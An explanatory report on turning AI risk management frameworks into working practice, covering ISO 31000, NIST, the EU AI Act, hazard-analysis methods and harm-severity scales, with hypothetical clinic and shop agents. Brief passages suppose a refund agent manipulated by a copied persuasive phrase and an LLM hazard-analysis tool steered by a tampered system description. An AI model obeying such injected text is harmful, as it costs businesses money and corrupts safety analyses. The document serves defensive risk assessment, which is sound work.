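# From AI risk guidance to working practice: how organisations find, judge, rank and respond to AI risks

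## What does an AI risk management framework ask an organisation to do?

An AI risk management framework is a published guide to finding, judging and reducing the harm that an organisation's AI systems could cause. Standards bodies write most of these frameworks and governments write some, a few of which are law. The organisations that use them are developers, which build AI models, and deployers, which use models in a product or service. A few developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models. Most deployers are ordinary companies such as banks, hospitals and shops.

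Companies have plenty of frameworks to choose from, but Partnership on AI reports in *Moving from Theory to Action in AI Risk Management* that they still ask for help in getting from a "nebulous and theoretical" approach to a practical one. The non-profit, which works with companies on responsible AI, also cites a survey of business leaders in which 88% reported regular use of AI in at least one business function. More than half of the respondents whose organisations use AI had seen at least one bad consequence.

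### The basic terms

A hypothetical example makes the terms easier to tell apart. A chain of clinics uses an AI assistant to read patients' messages and book appointments. The assistant occasionally marks a message about an urgent symptom as routine, and the patient waits nine days for an appointment.

The harm is what the patient suffers as their condition worsens during those nine days. A hazard is a source of potential harm, such as a capability, a fault or a badly set permission. The clinics have two hazards, because the assistant misreads some urgent messages and is allowed to book appointments without a nurse looking first. Severity is how bad the harm is for the people affected, including its depth, duration, reversibility and reach. Likelihood is the probability or frequency of the harm over a stated period or number of uses. It depends partly on exposure, which is the number of opportunities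 for the harm to occur. Risk combines likelihood and severity.

Suppose patients send 40,000 messages a month, one in 200 is urgent, and the assistant misfiles 2% of the urgent ones. That makes 200 urgent messages a month, four of them misfiled. The clinics could add a control, which is a measure that reduces the likelihood or severity of a harm. If the control is a rule that sends any message mentioning chest pain or heavy bleeding to a nurse, and it catches three of the four, one misfiled message a month remains. The residual risk is this remaining rate of misfiling combined with the severity of the harm it could cause.

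Not everyone defines "risk" this way. ISO 31000, the general risk management standard of the International Organization for Standardization, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be good or bad. A late launch or a missed saving on reception staff would count. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, has a narrower definition based on the probability and severity of harm to people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes its stages from ISO 31000 but gives priority to Guide 51 for the content. It also avoids the ISO 31000 term "risk treatment", because the term includes transferring a risk or simply accepting it. For example, if the clinics buy insurance against lawsuits, they have treated a risk in the broad sense, but they have not reduced the number of patients who wait nine days.

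### The ISO 31000 cycle

Most AI frameworks follow the order of work in ISO 31000, or something close to it.

An organisation begins by setting scope, context and criteria. The clinics write down what the assistant is for, who will use it, which systems it can reach and which tasks fall outside its role. They also have to consider unintended uses, since some patients will surely ask a booking assistant for medical advice, and a harm left out of scope is unlikely to be noticed later. They then set an acceptance criterion, a rule fixed in advance for how much risk they will tolerate, such as no more than one misfiled urgent message a quarter. Ziosi and colleagues point out that this early stage determines which impacts get attention, whom the organisation consults and how it will measure success.

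Next, the team identifies risks by listing their sources, the events that could follow, the controls already in place and the consequences. It enters each risk in a risk register, along with its owner, rating, controls and review date.

In the analysis step, the organisation assigns each entry a likelihood and a severity. The figure of four misfiled messages a month comes from this step. Calculating it is easier than finding out that the error rate is 2% rather than 0.2% or 10%.

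Evaluation compares the result with the criterion. Four a month is twelve a quarter, and the limit is one, so the clinics cannot accept the risk as it stands. They move to treatment and add the nurse rule, which reduces the figure to three a quarter, still above the limit. They can add another control, stop the assistant from booking anything that mentions a symptom, or drop the project. They can also loosen the criterion, but they set it beforehand so that such a change would be visible.

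The team then monitors the risk. If the share of urgent messages doubles in winter, the residual figure doubles to six a quarter, even though the assistant hasn't changed. If the developer updates the underlying model, the 2% may change. In either case the team repeats the analysis, which is why ISO 31000 describes a cycle. At every stage, the team also consults the people affected and keeps records.

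### How the main AI frameworks fit the cycle

The best-known American framework is the AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is voluntary and applies to any sector. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) summarises its four functions as Govern (oversight and accountability), Map (context and stakeholders), Measure (likelihood and impact) and Manage (controls and monitoring). NIST has added a playbook of suggestions and a profile for generative AI, which deals with problems such as confabulation (confident false statements) and harmful content.

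ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly publish two relevant AI standards. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts the ISO 31000 process to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system, meaning the policies, roles and objectives within which the process runs. An outside body can certify that an organisation conforms to ISO/IEC 42001. In the European Union, Article 9 of the AI Act legally requires providers of "high-risk" systems to manage risk. A provider is the company that puts the system on the market or into service, and it may well have built the system on somebody else's model.

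| ISO 31000 step | NIST framework 1.0 | ISO/IEC standards | AI Act, Article 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set scope and criteria | Map | 42001: policy, roles, objectives | Characterise the system and its operating conditions |
| Identify | Map | 23894 | Identify risks |
| Analyse | Measure | 23894 | Estimate risks, including those from foreseeable misuse |
| Evaluate | Manage | 23894 | Evaluate those risks and any others |
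| Treat | Manage | 23894 | Safer design, controls, user information and training |
| Monitor | Measure and Manage | 42001: continuous improvement | Test the system; keep the process running throughout its life |

The frameworks match only approximately in places. Govern and most of ISO/IEC 42001 apply to every row. Still, a company that has properly done the work under one framework has done much of what the others require.

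The age of the texts is a bigger problem than the differences between them. Ziosi and colleagues note that both ISO/IEC standards date from 2023 and mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task. A team can quickly write down the intended use of a CV sorter, but a general-purpose model is meant to do almost anything the customer asks, and what it can do depends on the prompt, the tools it can use and the software around it.

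On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) announced a draft of version 2.0 of its AI risk management framework and asked for public comment. The diagram published with the announcement has the same four functions as version 1.0, so companies that have organised their work under those headings can probably keep them. The headings do not show whether the steps beneath them have become more specific, which matters more to a company trying to use the framework.

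The draft is now called the SI Risk Management Framework, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence". Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in new official material. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term, and that for the order's purposes SI covers the existing legal definition of AI. The NIST draft is therefore not limited to superintelligence in the usual sense, a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. Some agencies still write "AI", according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

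### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

No provider has to comply with Article 9 yet. The original date was 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in July with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside products that already fall under EU safety legislation.

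Other parts of the Act do bind companies now. Eight banned practices, among them social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces, have been illegal since February 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview adds a ninth from December 2026, against systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline dates the rest:

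- The chapter on general-purpose models, the class that includes large language models, has applied since 2 August 2025.
- Most of the remaining rules took effect on 2 August 2026, and enforcement began.
- Since 2 December 2026 a transparency duty for AI-generated content has also covered certain systems that were on the market before August.

Irigoyen and colleagues note that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also requires an impact assessment from any organisation that processes personal data in a high-risk way, for instance by profiling people automatically. A company that sells CV-sorting software can therefore put off complying with Article 9 of the AI Act for a year, but it still has to assess risks in the meantime.

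One reason the EU gave for postponing the high-risk rules was that the supporting standards were not ready. Article 9 sets out a duty in general terms. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply the detail, and a provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

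By October, the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to a code of practice instead, which does not carry the same presumption.

### What makes a step operational

An employee can carry out an instruction without further interpretation when it comes with seven things:

- a named owner, who answers for the step
- an input, the material the owner works from
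- a test to apply to the input
- a threshold, the result that counts as a problem
- an action to take when the result crosses the threshold
- a deadline
- a record that somebody else can check

Without an owner the step waits for a volunteer. Without a threshold the test produces a number and then a meeting.

NIST's guidance on scope is a fair test case. As Ziosi and colleagues paraphrase it, NIST asks organisations to specify why they are developing the system, its particular features and requirements, who the relevant stakeholders are, and which settings will matter. The table compares that request with the seven elements and shows one way the clinics might fill the gaps, using illustrative figures.

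| Element | In NIST's request | What the clinics might write |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Blank | The head of patient services |
| Input | Blank | The supplier's documentation, a list of systems the assistant can reach, and 500 real messages from a trial |
| Test | Blank | A nurse and a receptionist separately mark each message that falls outside the written purpose |
| Threshold | Blank | More than five of the 500 |
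| Action | "Specify", with nothing to follow | Rewrite the scope, or block the uses that fall outside it |
| Deadline | Blank | Before launch, and within ten working days of any model update |
| Record | Four topics to cover | A signed and dated entry in the risk register |

Five of the seven are blank and two are half filled. This count is a little unfair to NIST, because the Govern function covers accountability, so an organisation that works through the whole framework will have to consider ownership there, and the playbook offers suggestions. Some of the blanks are also deliberate, since an agency writing for banks, clinics and shipyards could not name the right manager or choose a number that suits all of them.

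But somebody has to fill them, and a voluntary framework has no way of revealing when nobody has. The clinics could write and file two pages on the assistant's purpose, features, stakeholders and settings without mentioning that patients ask it about chest pain, and still claim in good faith to have done what NIST asks.

Official guidance can go further than this. Since 2019 Canada has required an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for every federal project that automates a decision about people. Irigoyen and colleagues describe a questionnaire, with 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation, that the project must complete before any code ships. The answers produce a score that places the system on one of four levels, each with required actions. Level I requires basic documentation. Level IV, which covers decisions such as parole, requires measures including outside peer review, a live human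 override and yearly recertification. The government publishes the results, and the Treasury Board can suspend a project that ignores the process.

Canada's rule can fill nearly every row of the table because it covers only one employer and one kind of system. But it is rigid, since a hazard that none of the 51 questions covers adds nothing to the score. An operational rule can also be ineffective, because a precise procedure carried out on schedule may still measure the wrong thing.

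### Why the blanks are there

Ziosi and colleagues offer a way to tell whether a blank exists because nobody knows what to write in it or because nobody has filled it in yet. They reviewed the literature on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, for each stage of risk management: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. At each stage they asked what established risk management calls for, what organisations now do, what frontier AI makes harder and which problems remain open. They then sorted the open problems by cause and named the groups best placed to work on each, including developers, deployers, regulators and outside evaluators.

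One cause is a lack of scientific or technical consensus. For example, methods for anticipating the misuse of a frontier model are immature, so a company looking for a standard test for foreseeable misuse will not find one that experts agree on. Developing such a test takes research rather than more diligence inside the company.

Developers of frontier models have also created their own safety practices, some of which conflict with established risk management or may undermine it. Capability thresholds seem to be an example. A developer that uses them chooses safeguards based on what a model can do, whereas a safety engineer trained on Guide 51 would expect an estimate of how probable and how severe the harm is. Either side may have the better case on a given point, but until they resolve the disagreement, a company can follow one body of good practice and breach the other.

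The last problem is failure to carry out what people already agree on. Model cards, short documents that state a model's intended uses and limits, have existed since 2019, but Ziosi and colleagues find that their adoption is still uneven. They also find that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically, though they could make at least an incomplete list without any new theory.

The review deliberately proposes no solutions, and it leaves out monitoring, record-keeping and communication to keep the task manageable. It also warns that a short list of problems at one stage doesn't necessarily mean that the stage works well, since it may be short because few people have studied that stage.

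The sorting helps the clinics straight away. They left the owner blank, which is a failure to carry out agreed practice, and a manager can fix it this week. The 2% error rate is harder to deal with. They can measure it on last month's messages, but there is no settled method for judging how far it will hold after the developer replaces the model.

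## How can a team find risks before they cause harm?

The clinics could count misfiled messages because somebody had already thought of misfiling. A harm that nobody has thought of is not in the risk register, so nobody measures it or adds a control for it. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power use several techniques to identify harms they might otherwise miss, and AI teams have begun to adopt these techniques.

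Another hypothetical example shows how the techniques differ. An online clothes shop runs a customer-service agent on a model rented from a developer. The agent can look up orders, send emails and refund up to £200 without asking anyone. A refund should return the price of the item, once, to the card that paid for it, within five working days.

### Lists of known risks

The easiest way to start is to read about the risks other people have already raised. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes a public database whose March 2026 version holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents, most of which are taxonomies that sort risks into types. The database classifies risks by whether a person or an AI system causes them, whether the cause is intentional, and whether they arise before or after deployment. It also sorts them into seven domains, such as misinformation, and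 24 subdomains.

Slattery and colleagues suggest using the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. The shop's team could work through it in an afternoon. Under fraud, the team would ask whether a customer could persuade the agent to refund a coat they have kept. Under multi-agent risks, it would consider customers who send their own AI agents to argue for refunds. Only 7% of the documents mention multi-agent risks, and the average document covers eight of the 24 subdomains, so a team using a single framework will probably miss whole categories.

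A team can consider a risk category and still miss a specific hazard within it. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. It can list and change events and send emails. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and sends the user's colleagues an email that mentions the appointment. There is no attacker, and each tool works as designed. Any decent checklist includes privacy, but a team could tick that box after securing the calendar against outsiders, without noticing that event titles can end up in emails.

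The database also omits likelihood, severity and interactions between risks, and it keeps growing. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the December 2025 version added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories. Many of these presumably overlap with older entries, but a team that worked through the whole list in November could easily have thought it had covered everything. Ziosi and colleagues cite earlier researchers' warning that taxonomies can give a false sense of completeness.

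### HAZOP guide words

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, starts from the system itself. The team writes down what each step is meant to do and then applies a fixed set of guide words to it, such as "no", "more" and "less". For each word, the team asks what a deviation from the intended step would look like, what could cause it and what would follow. The table shows four guide words applied to the shop's refund.

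| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The customer gets no money, although the agent has said it is on its way | The payment company accepts the refund, but the customer's bank returns it two days later because the account is closed | The customer waits for money that isn't coming |
| More | The agent refunds the same coat twice | The payment system is slow to reply, so the agent tries again | The shop loses the price of a coat, or reclaims it from a customer who has spent it |
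| Late | The refund takes five weeks | The agent waits for a warehouse scan that nobody made | The customer pays interest on a credit card |
| Other than | The agent cancels the customer's new order and leaves the old one unrefunded | The customer has two orders for the same coat | The customer has neither the coat nor the money |

The shop's fraud team would probably think of "more" without help, since it costs the shop money. "No" is easier to overlook because the shop keeps the money and the customer, still expecting the refund, may not complain for weeks. The guide words make the team consider both.

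The "no" row gives the team enough for the first half of a risk register entry.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent confirms a refund as soon as the payment company accepts it, and receives no notice if a bank returns the money |
| Event | A bank returns a refund after the agent has told the customer to expect it |
| Consequence | The customer goes without up to £200, and delays chasing it because of the agent's message |
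| People affected | Customers who have closed or switched accounts, and the staff who take their complaints |
| Existing controls | The finance team reviews returned payments at the end of each month, but nobody contacts the customer |

The second half covers the rating, owner, new controls and review date, which depend on judgements about severity and likelihood that the team has not yet made.

Other guide words may suit AI better. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes "no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if". In one of its exercises, a person has 90 minutes to apply these words to a system, without automated help, and find objections not yet on record. "Assumed" would have led the shop directly to its returned refunds, since the agent's message rests on the assumption that an accepted payment is a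 completed one. In another exercise, the person predicts how the hazards would shift if circumstances changed, for example if the human overseers had half the capacity or a second copy of the system were added.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, goes through a system function by function. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, set out seven steps, here with the shop's agent as the system:

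1. List the functions. The agent finds the order, decides whether it qualifies, sends the refund and tells the customer.
2. List the failure modes, the ways in which each function can go wrong. The agent might approve an order that is past the return date.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and score how likely the failure is to occur.
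5. Identify the controls that could detect it and score detection.
6. Multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.
7. Recommend actions, starting with the highest numbers.

A team that copies this list should check which way the detection scale runs. The usual convention gives a 10 to the failure that is hardest to detect. Rismani and colleagues describe the scale as running from least to most likely to be detected, which would give failures that staff would easily catch a higher priority than hidden ones.

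*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) calls this technique "bottom-up" because it starts with the failure of a part and predicts the effect on the whole. This makes it thorough where a part can fail. In the returned refund, however, the payment company accepted a valid request, the bank correctly rejected a payment to a closed account, and the agent reported what it had received. A careful analyst might still list "the message is wrong" as a failure mode, but the method gives no particular reason to consider it.

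### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, looks for hazards in the way parts interact, including parts that work properly. It has four steps.

The team first lists the people with a stake in the system, what each of them values, and the losses they could suffer. A customer values getting their money back, so the loss is not receiving it. The team then finds the hazard that could lead to this loss and writes a constraint to rule it out. For the shop, the constraint might be that the agent must not describe a refund as complete until the money has arrived.

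Next, the team draws the control structure, which shows the instructions and feedback that pass between people and systems. The agent sends an instruction to the payment company and gets an acceptance in return. A later rejection goes to the finance team's monthly report, but the drawing has no arrow from there to the agent or the customer. This missing feedback is the hazard in the register entry, and the team can find it without imagining a broken part.

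In the third step, the team asks whether each instruction would be unsafe if it were missing, wrong, mistimed, out of order, too long or cut short. Finally, the team works out why each unsafe instruction might occur and changes the design.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, tried a version of this on a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. With help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, they listed 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. The model generated the hazards from the losses in a few minutes for under two dollars. One hazard they say they would otherwise have missed was that the chatbot might send walkers to ecologically sensitive areas or out in dangerous conditions.

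They also treated a change of model version as an instruction that could be unsafe. Data scientists might upgrade too early, because they trust the new version without testing it with the trail database, or too late, because they have too much data to sort through. The shop could examine its developer's updates in the same way. When Hong and colleagues checked their own controls, they found that they had designed a monitoring dashboard but had made no one responsible for looking at it.

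This was an illustration, and Hong and colleagues did not test whether the 50 hazards included the ones that would later cause trouble. Some of the 50 are missing features rather than hazards, such as the lack of a central dashboard. People still had to decide which hazards mattered, and the researchers designed controls for only three.

The amount of work involved makes STPA hard to do without automation. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Using a language model reduces the work but adds another system that can go wrong. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and finds hazards in the tool itself, including model calls that leave no record and a tampered system description that steers the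 analysis. The shop could reasonably let a model suggest hazards, as long as someone who knows how refunds work reads the list and adds to it.

### Working backward from a feared outcome

A team can also start with a disaster and ask how it could happen. In a fishbone diagram, the feared outcome is the head of the fish and the possible causes are the bones. Suppose the shop fears losing £50,000 in wrongful refunds over a single weekend. Each refund is limited to £200, so this would take at least 250 refunds. One customer could post a phrase that reliably persuades the agent, and hundreds of others could copy it, or one person could open 250 accounts. The £200 limit would not prevent either. The exercise shows that the shop also needs a daily limit on total refunds, which is cheap to add.

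This is probably the most useful technique for harms with no precedent, because a team can start from an outcome it imagines, without any past cases. Incident databases can suggest outcomes, although they favour events that attracted publicity. Ziosi and colleagues report that earlier researchers recommended the fishbone diagram for highly uncertain risks from frontier AI, but thought it unsuitable for non-linear interactions such as competition between developers. A chain of causes does not easily show two companies each cutting their testing because the other has done so. The method is also limited to outcomes that participants already fear, so the choice of participants matters. A customer who once waited two months for a refund would suggest a different outcome than the finance director would.

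### Why general-purpose models strain these methods

HAZOP, FMEA and STPA work best when a team can define the system's purpose and boundaries, which is difficult for a general-purpose model.

A team has to state what it intends before it can apply a guide word, because "more" means little until somebody has said how much is right. The shop can state its intention for a refund in one sentence, but it would struggle to do so for "answer customers' questions", since a customer may ask whether a dye is safe for a child with eczema. Doshi and colleagues argue that companies should build agents for specific tasks, partly because precise safety requirements are so hard to write for an agent with a wide scope. The shop can follow this advice, but a company that gives every employee a general assistant cannot, and will have to choose a few uses to analyse and accept that they are only a sample.

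Ziosi and colleagues mention one attempt to adapt hazard analysis to this problem. The team starts from aspects of the AI system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of a field and the actions it can take, rather than from a purpose, and traces how each could lead to harm. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) offers a guideline for STPA that accounts for opaque models, uncertain capabilities and complex outputs.

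The system's boundary is just as hard to settle. The shop's refund passes through the agent, a payment company and a bank, while the model belongs to a developer and the evidence of a return comes from a warehouse. If the team draws the boundary at the payment request, its analysis stops when the request is marked "accepted" and misses the returned refund. Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on where to set the boundary when a system combines several suppliers' products. There is no standard way to list what a system depends on, or to say who is responsible where two parts meet. Some have proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of components like those that manufacturers use.

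Suppliers also know things that their customers don't. The shop cannot see what the developer trained the model on or which failures the developer found in testing, unless the developer tells it. The payment company may know how many refunds banks return, but it has no reason to think the figure matters to a chatbot. Even if each firm analyses its own part soundly, a hazard that arises between them can go unrecorded.

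Hazards come from permissions and context as well as from capability. The shop's model could answer questions about sleeve lengths for years without costing anyone £200, but once it can issue refunds, it has new hazards even though the model itself hasn't changed. Yet Ziosi and colleagues find that many frontier companies' safety frameworks concentrate on capabilities, such as helping to make weapons, and on tendencies, such as undermining safeguards. The frameworks are less systematic about how customers will configure and connect the model, which leaves much of the work of finding these hazards to deployers.

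Doshi and colleagues show what a deployer can do about a hazard of this kind. They use their calendar example to derive a requirement that emails must not include private details without the user's permission, then turn it into a rule that software outside the agent could enforce on every email. An automated search of a mathematical model of the system quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them, though it checked only bounded sequences of steps. They have not yet built the enforcement into a working agent.

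### What practitioners do

Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. This was a few months before the release of ChatGPT, so the study describes early practice in the field. Participants usually began by brainstorming possible harms, alone or with colleagues from other disciplines, and reading about similar technologies. After a system launched, they had no rigorous way to find new harms and relied on users, journalists and outside auditors to report them.

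The interviewer explained FMEA and STPA in about five minutes each, using a car tyre and a surgical technique as examples, then discussed each with participants for another ten. Most participants liked the structure, but they immediately asked how either method would work for a large language model with no defined application. One said it was very hard to get people to write down a model of an entire machine learning system. Others said that FMEA didn't systematically cover how people interact with the product, and that companies gave product teams little incentive to do this kind of analysis. These are first impressions, since nobody in the study carried out a full analysis.

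Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) later studied developers who build products on other organisations' models. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, they analysed interviews with 16 of these developers, surveyed another 86 and classified 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms.

When the interviewers asked about "AI safety", developers talked about concrete failures in their own products, such as invented facts, leaks of personal data, offensive answers and bugs in generated code. This may be partly because the interviewers steered people back to technical failures when they strayed into subjects like carbon emissions or superintelligence. The study shows how developers understand the term at work, but not that they ignore wider risks.

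Developers can test for failures they can name, and 14 of the 16 described testing. Far fewer described the work that comes before it. Five mentioned studying the model's background, three mentioned examining the data, and three mentioned working out who the users were and what would be sensitive for them. One developer said of anticipating failures, "What I ended up doing is basically the problems that I see". Guide words and the other techniques are meant to help a team find failures beyond the ones it already sees.

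Developers in the survey rated all eight concerns as important, with scores ranging only from 4.21 to 4.56 out of 5. Irresponsible and unintended use scored lowest, yet it figured in 30.9% of the incidents. These include cases of overreliance, such as a company that let software dismiss employees with no human check. The highest score went to problems in the data used to adapt a model, which appeared in only 7.6% of incidents, though outsiders rarely see such problems and so rarely report them. A team that spends all its time on the model and the data neglects a large source of known incidents.

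Half of the developers interviewed relied on their model suppliers to take precautions. One said of using Meta's models, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". In the survey, poor documentation from suppliers tied with a shortage of staff as the most strongly felt difficulty. Some 79% agreed that risk policies were hard to put into practice. For example, one interviewee's rules banned any "untrusted third-party library" without making clear which libraries counted.

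### The UK government's toolkit

The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published in September, tries to give public bodies a procedure they can use. An "AI governance officer" should ideally lead a team that includes engineers, security staff, lawyers, experts in the service and end users. The team works through a bank of questions in nine categories:

- financial
- legal and regulatory compliance
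- transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress
- technical robustness
- security
- people and the environment

The team records the results in a workbook or an existing risk register. The work starts when somebody proposes a use for AI, and the guidance suggests repeating it after trial releases and when the underlying model changes. Departments can also send their risks to a central team so that they can learn from each other's lists.

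The toolkit supplies three of the seven things that make a step operational: an owner, a starting set of questions and a record. It is weaker on the test and the threshold. Many questions ask only whether the team has "considered" something, and a busy team can answer yes to all of them in an hour. Reassessment should happen "as required", with no set deadline. The UK Government says the list of questions is not exhaustive and teams should build on it.

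The questions about suppliers are among the best. One is what contingency plans exist for failures in third-party data, software and infrastructure. The shop's team would have a good chance of finding the returned payments if it asked this about the payment company, and about refunds in particular. If it asked about "the AI solution" in general, it would probably write that the payment company has an excellent record.

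The *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, an interactive version from the government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), also suggests that a team test suppliers' products, require suppliers to report known problems, keep a backup and negotiate warranties.

Most of the questions in the bank concern data, models, law and the people involved. A team with an agent should add questions about each action the agent can take, such as whether it can act without approval, how often it can do so, and what message it will send the customer if the action fails.

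## How can physical, psychological, immediate and delayed harms be compared?

The register entry for the shop's returned refunds has no severity rating yet. It is easy to rate on its own, since a customer goes without up to £200 for some weeks. It is harder to rate when the same list includes a broken arm, a wrongly refused benefit, or a lonely customer who has stopped seeing friends because a chatbot is easier company. An organisation with one safety budget has to decide which of these is worse, and it needs more than an instruction to "assess severity" to do so.

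### The kind of harm and its timing

Whether a harm is physical or psychological is a separate question from when it appears. Physical harm is often sudden and psychological harm often slow, as people tend to assume, but it is easy to think of hypothetical examples of every combination.

| | At once | After a delay | By accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | A warehouse robot breaks a worker's arm | A patient gets worse for nine days because an assistant misfiled their message | A scheduling system sets a packing speed that damages workers' wrists over a year |
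| Psychological | An office worker opens a message and finds a faked intimate picture of herself | A man learns that a chatbot leaked what he confided to it a year ago | A user comes to depend on a chatbot for company and sees less of other people |
| Financial | A payment agent sends a tenant's rent to a stranger | A family loses its home months after a system wrongly refused it a benefit | An insurer's pricing model overcharges a customer by £2 a week for six years |

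Harms that build up gradually are harder to notice than immediate ones. A broken arm produces an accident report the same afternoon. When an insurer overcharges a customer by £2 a week, no single event prompts a report, and a team that rates the harm by the week will call it trivial. Over six years, the overcharge comes to £624 per customer, or £31.2 million if the insurer has 50,000 such customers.

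A harm's severity also depends on whether it is reversible, how long it lasts and how many people it affects. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) sorts harms into 66 types in 11 categories. It treats reversibility and duration separately because either can change how severe a harm is without changing its type.

They also coded how directly 11 ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and rights-based ethics, condemn each category of harm. On a scale where 3 means that every theory directly condemns the category, physical or medical harm averages 2.91, psychological and cognitive harm 2.45, and financial or occupational harm 1.91. These averages measure how widely the theories agree that a harm is wrong, not how bad it is, and they depend on the coders' reading of each theory. They are still a fair answer to a manager who doubts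 that psychological harm counts as harm.

The 66 types of harm overlap more than Khan and Prithula intend. "Technology induced trauma and torture" is under physical harm, "cognitive and psychological tech harm" is under digital harm, and mental health has its own entry elsewhere. A team that adds up harms by type could therefore count one person's mental breakdown three times.

### Four cases side by side

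Four hypothetical cases show how widely harms can differ on these dimensions. The last is set in the clinics discussed earlier, where nurses read fewer messages once the assistant sorts them.

| | Robot injury | Wrongly refused benefit | Emotional dependence | Loss of professional skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | A robot breaks a worker's arm | A faulty rule denies housing benefit to families who qualify | A user gradually replaces friends with a chatbot | Nurses get worse at spotting urgent messages |
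| Kind | Physical | Financial and to rights, then psychological | Psychological and social | Occupational for nurses, physical for patients |
| When it appears | At once | Weeks later, when the rent is due | By accumulation over months | By accumulation over years, until the assistant fails and a patient suffers |
| Can anyone undo it? | Mostly, since bones heal | The missing money, yes; an eviction, hardly | Unclear | The skill, probably, with practice; the patient's harm, perhaps not |
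| How long it lasts | Months | Months or years | Unknown | As long as the nurses go without practice |
| People affected | One per accident | Everyone to whom the rule applies | Perhaps a small share of a very large number of users | Every nurse in the chain, and their patients |

The robot injury is the easiest case to rate, but it may not be the worst for a single victim. The benefit refusal could make a family homeless, and it affects many families at once because the software applies the same mistake to all of them. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar real case in the Netherlands, where a system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly flagged thousands of families as cheating on childcare benefits. The families lost money and also suffered unequal treatment, so an assessor who recorded only one kind of harm per incident would have missed part of the harm.

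Loss of skill can also weaken a control without causing anything that anyone would report as an incident. The clinics' control against misfiling depends on a nurse's judgement, so if that judgement fades, the residual risk rises.

### A five-level severity scale

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, needed one scale for very different harms so that 272 experts could rate 24 AI risks. They adapted one from earlier scales by Hoffmann and Frase (2023) and Mylius (2024). It has five levels and a column for each of ten areas of harm. Four of the columns appear here in shortened form.

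| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Differential treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data | None to noticeable bias |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Clear to systemic discrimination |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
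| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people, up to widespread surveillance | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | A total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy | Systemic oppression on a global scale |

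The other six columns cover infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic or malicious content, human and civil rights, and democratic norms.

If harms at the same level are equally bad, the rows imply exchange rates between the columns. Level 3 starts at one death or a loss of $1 million. Level 4 starts at 100 deaths or $100 million, which is also $1 million a death. Level 5 starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, so the rate drops to $100,000 a death.

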